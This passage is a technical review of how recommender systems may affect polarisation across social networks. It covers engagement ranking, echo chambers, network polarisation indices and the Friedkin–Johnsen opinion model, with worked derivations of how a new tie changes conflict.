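# Recommender systems that predict and limit their effect on polarisation across a network

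## How recommenders can divide a network, and what a design that guards against it must do

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the posts, items or accounts a user sees. Recommenders run the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and X's suggestions of whom to follow. Most consider each user separately, ranking what is available by how likely that user is to click, reply or keep watching. Since the early 2010s, critics have argued that recommendations that suit each user can together divide a population into groups that seldom hear from each other or come to dislike each other. A smaller line of research tries to build recommenders that predict this collective effect and limit it while still showing users what they want to see.

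### From candidates to a feed

Platforms keep many details to themselves, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the common design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Three steps do most of the work. The software first gathers candidates: it cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500, either by taking recent posts from accounts the user follows or by running a small, fast version of the main model over everything else. It then scores each candidate. A model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance that this user will like, comment on or share this post, and a formula adds up those chances with weights:

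score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

Last, the recommender sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. Around these steps, platforms add filters for forbidden content, penalties for signs of low quality, and a reranking pass that can, for example, break up a run of posts by one author. Reranking works on the list as a whole, but only on one user's list at a time.

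Companies also care about loyalty, revenue and sometimes civic aims, but their recommenders optimise for engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives a practical reason. Nobody has a good way to trace a single ranking decision to its long-term results, whereas every post in a feed immediately shows whether the user reacted. The predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, and Narayanan attributes both the power and the danger of recommenders to this aggregate accuracy.

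A feed recommender decides which posts a user sees today, while a people recommender changes the network itself by suggesting accounts to follow or befriend. When a user accepts a suggestion, the new tie keeps delivering posts long afterwards. Such systems commonly rely on homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Tommasel, Rodriguez and Godoy (2021), in *I Want to Break Free! Recommending Friends from Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that this assumption narrows the range of people a user meets and can reinforce existing groups.

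### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and the suspected loop

An echo chamber is a group of connected users who mostly see opinions like their own. A filter bubble is the narrowed selection of content that one user sees because of personalisation. Either can exist without the other. Users who follow only people they agree with and read their posts in chronological order are in an echo chamber that ranking software did not create. A viewer with no friends or subscriptions on a video site can still end up in a filter bubble.

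Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, trace "echo chamber" to Cass Sunstein and "filter bubble" to Eli Pariser, but then use "echo chamber" for both. Sadiq and Shukla (2026), in *Consensus or conflict?*, distinguish the two and treat polarisation as a separate, possible later result in people's attitudes. The stricter usage is more helpful for designing a recommender, because a change in ranking may open a filter bubble without changing the ties within an echo chamber.

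In the suspected feedback loop, a user lingers on a few posts that lean one way, and the recommender fills the next session with similar ones. The user's opinion moves a little towards those posts, or the user follows two of the accounts behind them. The next model trains on a log of the user's clicks and follows, which doesn't distinguish the tastes the user arrived with from those the recommendations helped to form.

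Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, wrote such a loop down for a single user. Their system describes the user by a vector of numbers u and each item by a vector x. The product s = u·x is the item's score, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the predicted chance that the user will like it. High-scoring items come up more often. The user's true chance of liking the item then departs from the prediction by a drift:

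true chance − σ(s) = γ · α · r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how impressionable the user is, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the true chance between 0 and 1. α equals 1 − σ(s) for scores of zero or more and σ(s) for negative scores. If γ = 0.2, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like for an item with a score of 0.5, but the true chance is 69%. For a score of −0.5, it predicts 38%, but the true chance is 31%. The next update raises the score if the item gets more likes than predicted and lowers it if the item gets fewer, and the prediction is then off again at the new score.

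Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the catalogue is varied enough for the item vectors to span the whole space, the expected updates stop only at u = 0, where the user has no preferences. From any other start, the vector u grows longer at every step. This result depends heavily on the drift, which disappears when γ is zero. The theorem therefore describes what happens if people are impressionable, without establishing how impressionable they are.

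The model also has no ties between accounts. An experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues provides evidence that such ties can change. Nature Asia reports that users on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts, and that switching other users back to a chronological feed did little to change whom they followed. We would expect this if users keep following accounts after the ranking that led them to those accounts is removed.

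Researchers disagree about how strong the whole loop is. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that the results vary with the method. Researchers who map who connects with whom tend to find echo chambers, while those who survey people's wider media diets tend not to. Of the 60 studies that Sadiq and Shukla reviewed, only 14 traced or modelled how a user's reaction affects the next recommendation. The evidence that recommenders shape what people see was stronger than the evidence that they polarise anyone.

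*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In the filter-bubble experiments, some participants got recommendations mostly from the side of the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slant changed what people watched, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. A session of 15 to 30 minutes cannot show what months of retraining would do, and Liu and colleagues stress the same limit for long-term exposure. The results do count against the idea that a few slanted suggestions radicalise viewers in large numbers.

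### Why the effect on a network is not a sum

Suppose an online forum has two camps of a hundred members each, and the camps learn about each other only through ten members who follow somebody in the other camp. A people recommender offers each of the ten a more congenial account in their own camp, and each switches to it from the account they followed in the other camp. If a researcher tests the offer on only one member, almost nothing changes, because the other nine still bring in news and that member hears it from friends. Ten such tests, run separately, would each show an effect close to zero, even though the camps lose all contact when all ten members accept.

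Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one user's treatment affects other users. Because of interference, the usual platform experiment, which compares a small treated group with everybody else, is a weak guide to what a full launch would do.

Other effects run in opposite directions for individuals and for the population. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews research on online retail, which found that recommenders can widen what each individual explores while concentrating demand overall. For example, if every reader discovers the same book outside their habits, each reader's shelf becomes more varied even though the shelves become more alike.

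Thresholds also make a recommender's effects harder to predict. In a simulation in Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feeds barely changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Narayanan attaches no weight to the exact figures, but doubling the measured effect of the smaller cut would have badly underestimated the effect of the larger one.

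### What X's ranking amplified

The most direct recent study of a working feed is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026). The researchers recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected two feeds from each participant: "Following", which shows posts from accounts the person has chosen, and "For You", which the algorithm ranks. A language model then labelled the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, from a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. This let the researchers estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You", and compare them with the values participants said they held.

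Participants tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values like their own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between participants' values and those the algorithm amplified averaged −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). The algorithm amplified posts expressing rule conformity, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A replication also found a lower correlation for Democrats than for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive.

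Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. The posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.31, while a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.20. A user who argues with an irritating post may therefore be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those may bring still more.

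As Epstein and colleagues say, the explanation is plausible but still untested, because every result here is a correlation. The data on behaviour are also thin, with 961 engagements by 149 people, including roughly 65 replies if the 6.8% refers to those same engagements. The analysis covers posts from followed accounts and leaves out the strangers' posts that X mixes in. The ranking has also changed since then. *X algorithm* (2026), the notes to a May code release by xAI, which runs X, describes a ranker built on a neural network from xAI's Grok language model.

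Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, concludes that users engage more with content they disagree with. This conclusion goes beyond the data, since the likes and reposts suggest that users engage more with content they agree with.

Even with those limits, the finding complicates the filter-bubble story. A bubble would show people posts that agree with them, but this feed favoured posts that jarred with them. If the feed does harm, the more likely harm is affective polarisation, a growing coldness towards the other side, and more exposure to the other side seems unlikely to remedy that. Matching the feed to each user's stated values would not be enough either. Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that does this, and Epstein concedes that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

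### The four parts of a guarded design

In 2011 Pariser gave the worry its popular name, the filter bubble. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes mathematical work on network optimisation from 2018 onwards. Researchers first computed the network that would minimise division, then chose a few links to add to an existing network, then adjusted the strength of links. By 2023 they were examining how popular link recommenders affect conflict. Tommasel and colleagues proposed an "echo chamber-aware" friend recommender in 2021, and large field tests on X followed in 2025 and 2026. Together, these studies supply the four parts a recommender needs to limit its own effect on a network: a measure, a prediction, a way to act, and a test on real users.

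The measure is a number for how divided the network is, and choosing it means deciding what counts as harm. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017), the preprint that opened the optimisation work, presents the problem as a choice between two suggestions. If a recommender introduces a supporter of a new motorway to an opponent, disagreement between connected users rises immediately. If their opinions later move closer together, the spread of opinion in the population falls. A recommender that minimised only disagreement would never introduce them. Many algorithms therefore minimise the sum of disagreement and spread, known as conflict, though that sum does not measure how warmly the two people feel about each other.

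Before anyone sees a recommendation, the prediction estimates how it would change the measure. As the forum with ten bridging members shows, this requires the network as an input and not just the user's history. Most designs use a model of opinion change, very often the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person's expressed opinion is a weighted average of their own starting opinion and their neighbours' expressed opinions. *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (2023) acknowledges that this model has no backfire effect, so contact with an opponent can never harden anyone's view. This is a serious omission on a platform where people reply to what annoys them.

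A recommender can act on ties by suggesting different accounts, on feed weights by changing how often each followed account appears, or on items by reranking posts. The 2023 rebalancing method keeps all of a user's follows and shifts feed weight among them, which preserves the user's total engagement within the model. New ties last longer than a reordered feed, but the user has to accept them.

Without the test, designers can only check the other three parts against one another. The 2017 preprint reports a roughly 60,000-fold reduction in polarisation and disagreement on a network of Reddit users who discuss politics. That figure was calculated for a version of the network redesigned by an algorithm, assuming that opinions follow the model's equations. An experiment published in November 2025 changed how much hostile political content appeared in the feeds of real X users. Their feelings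 towards the other party moved by about two degrees on a thermometer scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called that shift meaningful, about as much as three years of ordinary change. The two results can't be compared directly because they measure different things, and only the experiment measured people's actual feelings.

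## Measuring polarisation across a whole network

To measure how polarised a network is, a recommender needs to know each user's opinion and who is connected to whom. Platforms store the connections, but the software usually has to estimate the opinions because few users ever place their own views on a scale.

### Estimating what each user thinks

Researchers usually write user i's opinion as a single number, zᵢ. *Opinion dynamics* lists the scales in use, which range from yes or no, to five-point survey answers, to any value between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. Converting a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-1 scale doubles every gap between two people's opinions and quadruples any index based on squared gaps, so scores on different scales are not comparable.

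The easiest evidence of a user's opinions to collect is the list of accounts they follow. The method for estimating opinions from it comes from political science, where researchers infer a legislator's position, or "ideal point", from votes. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) places legislators and bills in one space, where a shorter distance means greater affinity. On a social network, well-known accounts take the place of the bills, and the software looks for positions that put most users near the accounts they follow. This can misplace a journalist who follows politicians of every party, and there is almost nothing to infer from if someone follows only football clubs. The method is also circular, because a system that infers opinions from follows will tend to find that people follow those who agree with them. Recommending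 accounts to follow makes this worse, since each accepted suggestion changes the user's estimated opinion even if their actual opinion stays the same.

What users share is less closely tied to whom they follow. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023), in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, estimated Twitter users' leanings from what they shared. Their polarisation score for the 2020 US presidential election fell sharply on election day because people looked moderate when they shared results from neutral outlets, especially the Associated Press.

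A text classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, can instead guess a user's side from the wording of their posts. Sarcasm, quotation and new slogans mislead it, and it can't classify users who never post. Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence that users are on the same side. In *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) linked Twitter users who used the same hashtags or cited the same websites, and the resulting groups overlapped heavily even on bitterly disputed topics.

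Language models handle context better and don't need retraining for each topic. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used one to identify posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Judging a person's politics is harder than judging one post. A model may rely on stereotypes about dialect, age or home town, and those errors would be in the same direction for whole groups of users.

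All these methods estimate expressed opinions. Many models of opinion change also require people's innate opinions, but Hohmann and colleagues point out that these cannot be read from social media data. They also doubt that people have stable innate opinions, because surveys often find that individuals' views on single issues are inconsistent and volatile.

### Spread and disagreement

Two simple indices underlie most of the optimisation work. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* defines opinion polarisation P and disagreement D as

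P = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

D = Σ over ties aᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

where z̄ is the average opinion and aᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between users i and j. P is the statistical variance before division by the number of users, so it grows with the population, and a comparison between networks of different sizes has to use the average instead.

Networks that are divided in different ways can have the same P. P is 2 for a group split into two camps, with four people holding the opinion 0.5 and four holding −0.5. It is also 2 for a group of six neutral people and two isolated extremists, one at 1 and one at −1.

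P does not measure segregation. For example, eight people sit at a round table, each with ties only to the two people beside them. Four hold the opinion 1 and four hold −1, so P is 8 however they sit. If the two sides sit in separate blocks, only two of the eight ties join opponents, and D is 2 × 2² = 8. If the sides alternate, all eight ties join opponents, and D is 8 × 2² = 32.

The segregated table therefore has the lower conflict, with P + D equal to 16 against 40. An algorithm that minimised conflict while treating opinions as fixed would seat people in blocks. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the segregated table has the higher conflict once neighbours have pulled each other's opinions together, so minimising the index makes sense only with a model of how opinions change.

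*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, adds to the confusion by using "polarization" to mean the average distance between connected users, which is a form of disagreement. Its formula gives the alternating table four times the score of the segregated one. The survey adds that a polarised network must also split into communities, but the formula doesn't capture this.

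Errors in the estimated opinions raise both indices. If each estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ², then on average P rises by (n − 1)σ², where n is the number of users, and D rises by 2σ² for every tie of strength 1. At the table of eight, errors with σ = 0.5 add an average of 1.75 to P and 4 to D. A platform that replaced a poor classifier with a better one would therefore measure less polarisation even if nobody's opinion had changed.

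### Who hears whom

An index of echo chambers has to bring opinions and ties together. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced the neighbours correlation index, or NCI. For each user they average the opinions of the accounts the user follows, and then compute the correlation between users' own opinions and these averages:

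NCI = corr(zᵢ, average of zⱼ over i's neighbours)

An NCI of 1 means that people's opinions rise and fall exactly with their neighbours' opinions, and −1 means that they run exactly opposite. The NCI is 0.71 for the table in blocks and −1 for the alternating table.

The NCI is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on how extreme people's opinions are. If every opinion moved halfway to the centre, P would fall to a quarter of its value and the NCI wouldn't change. The NCI also compares users only with their immediate neighbours, so it can be the same whether a user surrounded by allies is two steps from the nearest opponent or twenty.

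Random-walk controversy, or RWC, looks further. Garimella and colleagues designed it to detect disputes without knowing anybody's opinion. They first draw a network of the people discussing a topic, with ties that suggest agreement. A partitioning algorithm splits the network into two sides, X and Y, with as few ties between them as it can manage. On each side, the users with the most ties count as influencers. An imaginary walker then starts from a random user, moves along random ties, and stops on reaching any influencer. After many such walks,

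RWC = P_XX · P_YY − P_XY · P_YX

where P_XY is the share of walks ending in Y that began in X. If 90% of the walks ending on each side also began there, RWC is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. If starting and finishing sides are unrelated, it is 0.

The result depends on what counts as a tie. Garimella and colleagues used retweets, which usually signal endorsement, and required two retweets between a pair of users because a single one proved unreliable. *Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) divided users into ten equal groups by political leaning and compared retweets with mentions. On the retweet network, about 80% of walks that began in the two groups at one end of the scale finished in the three groups at that end. Walks along mentions were much more likely to finish far from where they began on the scale, probably because people mention opponents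 to criticise them. A platform that counted angry replies as ties could therefore mistake a bitter argument for integration.

The same recommender can also move RWC and the NCI in opposite directions. Cinus and colleagues ran simulations in which they split users by known opinions instead of with a partitioning algorithm. A recommender based on overlapping neighbours raised the NCI when like-minded ties were common but communities were not yet separate. Its effect on RWC was generally small and slightly negative. Recommenders that search further through the network raised RWC, probably because they kept finding candidates deeper inside the user's own community.

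### Why random networks can look divided

Partitioning algorithms split a network into two sides even when it has no real divide. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) examined how this affects RWC and seven other structural scores, which are computed from ties alone. They randomly shuffled the ties in 203 Twitter networks, keeping each user's number of ties the same, then partitioned and scored the networks again.

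A network of tweets about a British election debate had an RWC of 0.57, while its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. For a Finnish network about a proposed law on transgender people, the real score was 0.68 and the shuffled average was 0.74. The Finnish discussion was more polarised by raw score, although it was slightly less divided than chance would produce. Two features of ordinary social networks can raise the score even when the ties are shuffled. When users have only a few ties each, an algorithm can nearly always find a way to split the network that cuts few ties, and a user with very many ties stops most random walkers before they can cross to the other side.

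The correction is to subtract what chance would give:

corrected score = score of the real network − average score of its shuffled versions

This gives 0.30 for the election debate and −0.06 for the Finnish law. Salloum and colleagues averaged over 500 shuffles of each network. They also proposed dividing the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores to show how unusual the real network is.

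To test the correction, they labelled most of the networks as polarised or not by reading samples of the tweets, and used existing labels for 20. They then measured how well each score separated the two kinds of network, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Results for the uncorrected scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. Correction improved these results by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score did better than the best uncorrected one. An index that compares the density of ties within and between groups was one of the simplest scores and one of the best. The labels are judgements about text, so the test shows that the two methods agree more often after correction, but not that either is right.

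The correction matters especially for a people recommender, which may add ties. Structural scores tend to fall as users gain ties, even in random networks, so a recommender that merely made everyone follow more accounts could appear to reduce polarisation. Salloum and colleagues give a similar warning about a well-known field experiment in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised. If the researchers had relied on RWC, the extra activity might have lowered the score and led them to the opposite conclusion.

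### Distance through the network

Hohmann and colleagues wanted one index that would respond to extreme opinions, to separate communities, and to how those communities link up. They place opinions on the scale from −1 to 1 and compute

δ = √(zᵀ L⁺ z)

Here z is the list of opinions, and L is the network's Laplacian, a table with each user's number of ties on the diagonal and −1 wherever two users have a tie. L has no ordinary inverse, so the formula uses the nearest substitute, the pseudo-inverse L⁺. If we treat each opinion as a temperature and let heat flow along ties, δ is large when the network takes a long time to reach an even temperature. Many short routes between hot and cold users make δ small.

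For the table in blocks δ is 3.46, and for the alternating table it is 1.41. This is the reverse of the order that D gives, for an algebraic reason. If z̃ is the list of opinions after subtracting the average, then P = z̃ᵀz̃, D = z̃ᵀLz̃ and δ² = z̃ᵀL⁺z̃, so P² ≤ D · δ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. P is fixed if opinions don't change, so a designer who keeps reducing disagreement, D, by rearranging ties must eventually increase δ, pushing opponents further apart in the network.

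Hohmann and colleagues tested δ on simulated networks of 1,000 people. When they moved opinions towards the extremes on a network without communities, δ rose almost fourfold, while RWC and assortativity, a close relative of the NCI, did not detectably change. Separating eight like-minded communities raised δ about fivefold. Cutting each community's links to all communities except those closest to it in opinion then tripled δ but hardly changed assortativity.

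Among three Twitter debates from 2015 and 2016, the abortion network scored highest on the polarisation measure δ. Opinions on abortion were far apart, and the two camps were about the same size. Ranking the networks by the share of ties between opposing sides would have made abortion the least divided, at 3%, compared with less than 2% for gun control and Obamacare.

The index has no upper limit, and Hohmann and colleagues warn against comparing networks whose opinions come from different methods. It also places everyone on one axis with two poles, which suits American politics better than a parliament with eight parties. The straightforward calculation becomes impractical above roughly 10,000 users, but faster solvers exist. *Fast Node Vector Distance Computations using Laplacian Solvers* (2023) reports practically identical results on congressional networks, with errors of around 10⁻⁸.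 A harder problem is that δ is defined only if some path joins every pair of users. In the forum with ten bridging members, δ would rise as they dropped their ties to the other camp, then become undefined when the last one did and the camps were completely separated.

### Dislike as a separate quantity

Two groups can come to detest each other while their opinions and ties stay the same, in which case none of the indices above would change. This affective polarisation has to be measured separately, and most evidence of it comes from surveys.

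The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers often report the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60. If they lower their own party's rating to 60, the gap shrinks to 40, even though they like the other party no better. Reporting the other party's rating separately therefore helps, as researchers did in the field experiment that reranked hostile posts on X.

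Other survey questions measure social distance by asking whether people would accept a supporter of the other side as a friend, a neighbour or an in-law. Hohmann and Coscia (2025), in *Estimating affective polarization on a social network*, note that such answers record intentions, which may differ from how people behave. Their alternative uses messages. For every pair of users who interact, they take the gap between the two opinions and a hostility score between 0 and 1. They then multiply the rank correlation between the two, ρ, by the network distance:

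α = ρ · δ

A high α means that people are more hostile the more they disagree, and that opponents are far apart in the network. In about 47 million tweets about COVID-19 by US users, α was low in February 2020 and rose to high levels over the following months as more people joined the discussion.

Since ρ is a correlation, α measures whether hostility increases with disagreement, not how much hostility there is. On a forum where everyone insults allies and opponents alike, ρ and α would both be near zero. A platform can compute the index continuously from data it already has, but this does not replace asking people how they feel.

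### Disagreement that a democracy needs

P reaches zero only when everybody holds the same opinion. That makes it a strange thing to minimise in a democracy, where parties are supposed to offer different programmes and minorities to argue for unpopular causes. Suppose a share p of n people support a reform (opinion 1) and the rest oppose it (opinion −1). P is then 4np(1 − p). It nearly triples as support grows from 10% to 50%, and falls only once a majority supports the reform. A recommender built to hold P down would therefore work against a minority movement while it was gaining support.

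Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) accepts that conflict should continue and proposes making it more constructive, an approach called "conflict transformation". A later essay by Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe to distinguish constructive from destructive conflict. In a healthy democracy, opponents are adversaries who fight to win but accept each other's right to do the same. Conflict turns destructive when they become enemies and a quarrel about policy becomes one about who people are. The essay therefore holds that being far apart on issues is not necessarily a problem, and recommends affective polarisation as a reasonable place to start measuring.

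This answers much of the objection, though coldness isn't always a fault either. A persecuted group has good reason to rate its persecutors at 0 on a thermometer, but prejudice can produce the same score. The essay acknowledges that justice sometimes requires conflict and that an absence of violence can hide deeper problems. It argues that platforms should still reward constructive conduct from all sides, because they are not equipped to decide which side is right and should not have the power to do so.

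Stray wants platforms to monitor measures such as the feeling thermometer continuously, judge new features by them, and possibly build them into the ranking objective. But a recommender choosing among 500 candidates cannot survey its users about each one, so it needs an index that software can calculate in advance. P is a poor choice because it rewards agreement. Network distance is closer to Stray's aim if the software holds opinions at their current values, so that only better routes between opponents can lower the score. The new contact may still consist of insults, so the designer also has to ask users afterwards how they feel about the other side.

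## Predicting the effect of one recommendation with a model of opinion change

Polarisation indices measure the current state of a network. To choose between two suggestions, a recommender has to estimate what an index would be after the user accepted each one. Accepting a suggestion creates a new tie, which changes people's opinions as well as their connections. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model predicts how those opinions would change.

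### How opinions settle

In an older model by Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly average the opinions around them, and a connected network normally ends in complete agreement. Friedkin and Johnsen gave each user i an innate opinion sᵢ that never changes. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, describe it as the opinion a person would hold with no outside influence. The expressed opinion zᵢ starts at sᵢ, and in each round every user replaces it with an average:

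new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is again the strength of the tie between i and j. If every tie has strength 1, a person's innate opinion counts as much as one neighbour's opinion. It makes up half the average for someone with one tie and a tenth for someone with nine.

Suppose four users have innate opinions 1, 1, −1 and −1. Users 1 and 2 have a tie, and so do users 3 and 4. Each user agrees with their only neighbour, so no opinions change. Opinion polarisation P, the sum of squared deviations from the average opinion, is 4, and disagreement D, the sum of squared differences across ties, is 0.

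A recommender now suggests user 3 to user 2, and they connect. In the first round, user 2's opinion becomes 1/3, the average of their innate opinion (1), user 1's opinion (1) and user 3's opinion (−1). In the second round, user 1 moves to 2/3, while user 2 moves back up to 5/9 because user 3 has also moved closer. The changes get smaller, and the four opinions settle at 5/7, 3/7, −3/7 and −5/7.

We can find these values without running the rounds. Once opinions have settled, the old and new values of zᵢ are the same, and multiplying out the update rule gives one equation per user:

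2z₁ − z₂ = 1
−z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃ = 1
−z₂ + 3z₃ − z₄ = −1
−z₃ + 2z₄ = −1

Each user's own opinion has a coefficient of one plus the user's number of ties, and each neighbour's opinion has a coefficient of −1. The coefficients therefore form the matrix I + L, where L is again the network's Laplacian and I is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry. The equilibrium for any network is

z = (I + L)⁻¹ s

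Unlike L, I + L always has an inverse, so the model still works when no ties remain between two camps. Each row of (I + L)⁻¹ shows how much each user's innate opinion contributes to one user's expressed opinion. For user 1, the shares are 13/21 from user 1, 5/21 from user 2, 2/21 from user 3 and 1/21 from user 4. The new tie has given user 4 a small influence on user 1, although the two are not directly connected.

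### The effect of a new tie on conflict

Two users with a tie pull on each other equally strongly, so the pulls cancel out in the total and the average expressed opinion equals the average innate opinion. In this model, a recommender can change how far opinions spread but not where their average lies. If we subtract that average from every opinion, P = zᵀz and D = zᵀLz. Conflict, C, is then

C = P + D = zᵀ(I + L)z = zᵀs = sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s

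We can compute zᵀs by multiplying each user's innate opinion by their expressed opinion and adding up the results. After the introduction, P is 68/49 and D is 44/49, so C has fallen by 12/7, from 4 to 16/7.

Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, derived a formula that gives this change directly. Adding a tie of strength 1 between users i and j changes C by

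ΔC = −(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹b)

where b is a list with +1 for user i, −1 for user j and 0 for everyone else, and z and L describe the network before the new tie. For users 2 and 3, the squared gap is 2² = 4 and bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹b is 4/3, so the change is −4 / (7/3) = −12/7.

The proof takes a few lines. Adding the tie turns L into L + bbᵀ, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the new inverse:

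(I + L + bbᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + L)⁻¹ − (I + L)⁻¹bbᵀ(I + L)⁻¹ / (1 + bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹b)

Multiplying by sᵀ on the left and s on the right turns the two inverses into the new and old values of C. Since bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s = zᵢ − zⱼ, the remaining term is the squared gap divided by the denominator. The same identity shows that the new tie divides the gap by that denominator. C therefore falls by the gap before the tie multiplied by the gap after it, which is 2 × 6/7 in the example.

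The term r = bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹b is a kind of distance between users i and j. Wang and Kleinberg explain it by counting rooted forests. To form a rooted forest, we keep some of the ties, with no loops among them, and mark one user in each connected piece as its root. To get r, we count the forests in which i is a root and j is in another piece, add the number in which j is a root and i is in another piece, and divide the sum by the total number of forests. The four-user network before the introduction has nine forests. User 2 is a root in a different piece from user 3 in six of them, and user 3 is a root in a different piece from user 2 in six, so r = (6 + 6)/9 = 4/3.

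Wang and Kleinberg conclude that the best new tie joins two users who are close in the network but far apart in opinion. The gap in opinion matters much more than the distance. For ties of strength 1, r never exceeds 2, so distance can reduce the effect to no less than a third of what it would be if r were 0. For users with many ties, r is even smaller. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, give a bound on the entries of (I + L)⁻¹ which implies that r is below 0.08 for two users with 50 ties each. For such users, the formula gives almost exactly the squared gap in opinion.

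But a tie lasts longer than any one topic, and two people who disagree about taxes may agree about immigration. Wang and Kleinberg therefore also averaged the change in C over innate opinions drawn independently at random with variance σ²:

average ΔC = −σ² · |(I + L)⁻¹b|² / (1 + r)

The new numerator is large when the two users have different positions relative to everyone else. In a simulated network, Wang and Kleinberg connected two dense clusters of 100 users through two small groups, one better connected than the other. New ties within a cluster reduced conflict least on average, while ties between the clusters reduced it much more, especially when both users already had contacts in the better-connected group.

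The formula for a single topic has the practical advantage of not using innate opinions, which a platform cannot observe. Chitra and Musco recovered innate opinions by running the model backwards, with s = (I + L)z, but this magnifies errors. If a platform overestimates the expressed opinion of a user with 50 ties by 0.05, its estimate of that user's innate opinion will be 2.55 too high, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chitra and Musco had to clip their estimates to this range. The single-topic formula avoids running the model backwards, provided that the expressed opinions have already settled.

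### Why conflict falls while its parts can rise

Under the formula, C never rises, because the numerator is a square and the denominator is positive. A new tie lowers the relative weight of both users' innate opinions. For users 2 and 3, the weight drops from a half to a third. This drop only partly explains why C never rises, since the new neighbour's opinion may be more extreme than the innate opinion it displaces.

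A fuller one comes from Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*. They showed that a user who follows the update rule is minimising a cost, the squared shift from the user's innate opinion plus the squared gaps to the neighbours' opinions. Chitra and Musco add that the settled opinions minimise a total for the whole network:

U = D + Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)²

A new tie adds a squared gap to this total, and a square cannot be negative, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. Wang and Kleinberg state the link to conflict as a conservation law:

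C + U = sᵀs

The right-hand side contains only innate opinions, so it is the same for every network. To prove the law, we rearrange the equilibrium equation as Lz = s − z. Then D = zᵀ(s − z), and adding the squared shift (s − z)ᵀ(s − z) gives U = sᵀ(s − z) = sᵀs − C. In the example, D is 44/49 and the squared shifts add up to 40/49, so U is 12/7. Adding the conflict of 16/7 gives 4, the same total as before the introduction. Since U can't fall when users gain a tie, C can't rise.

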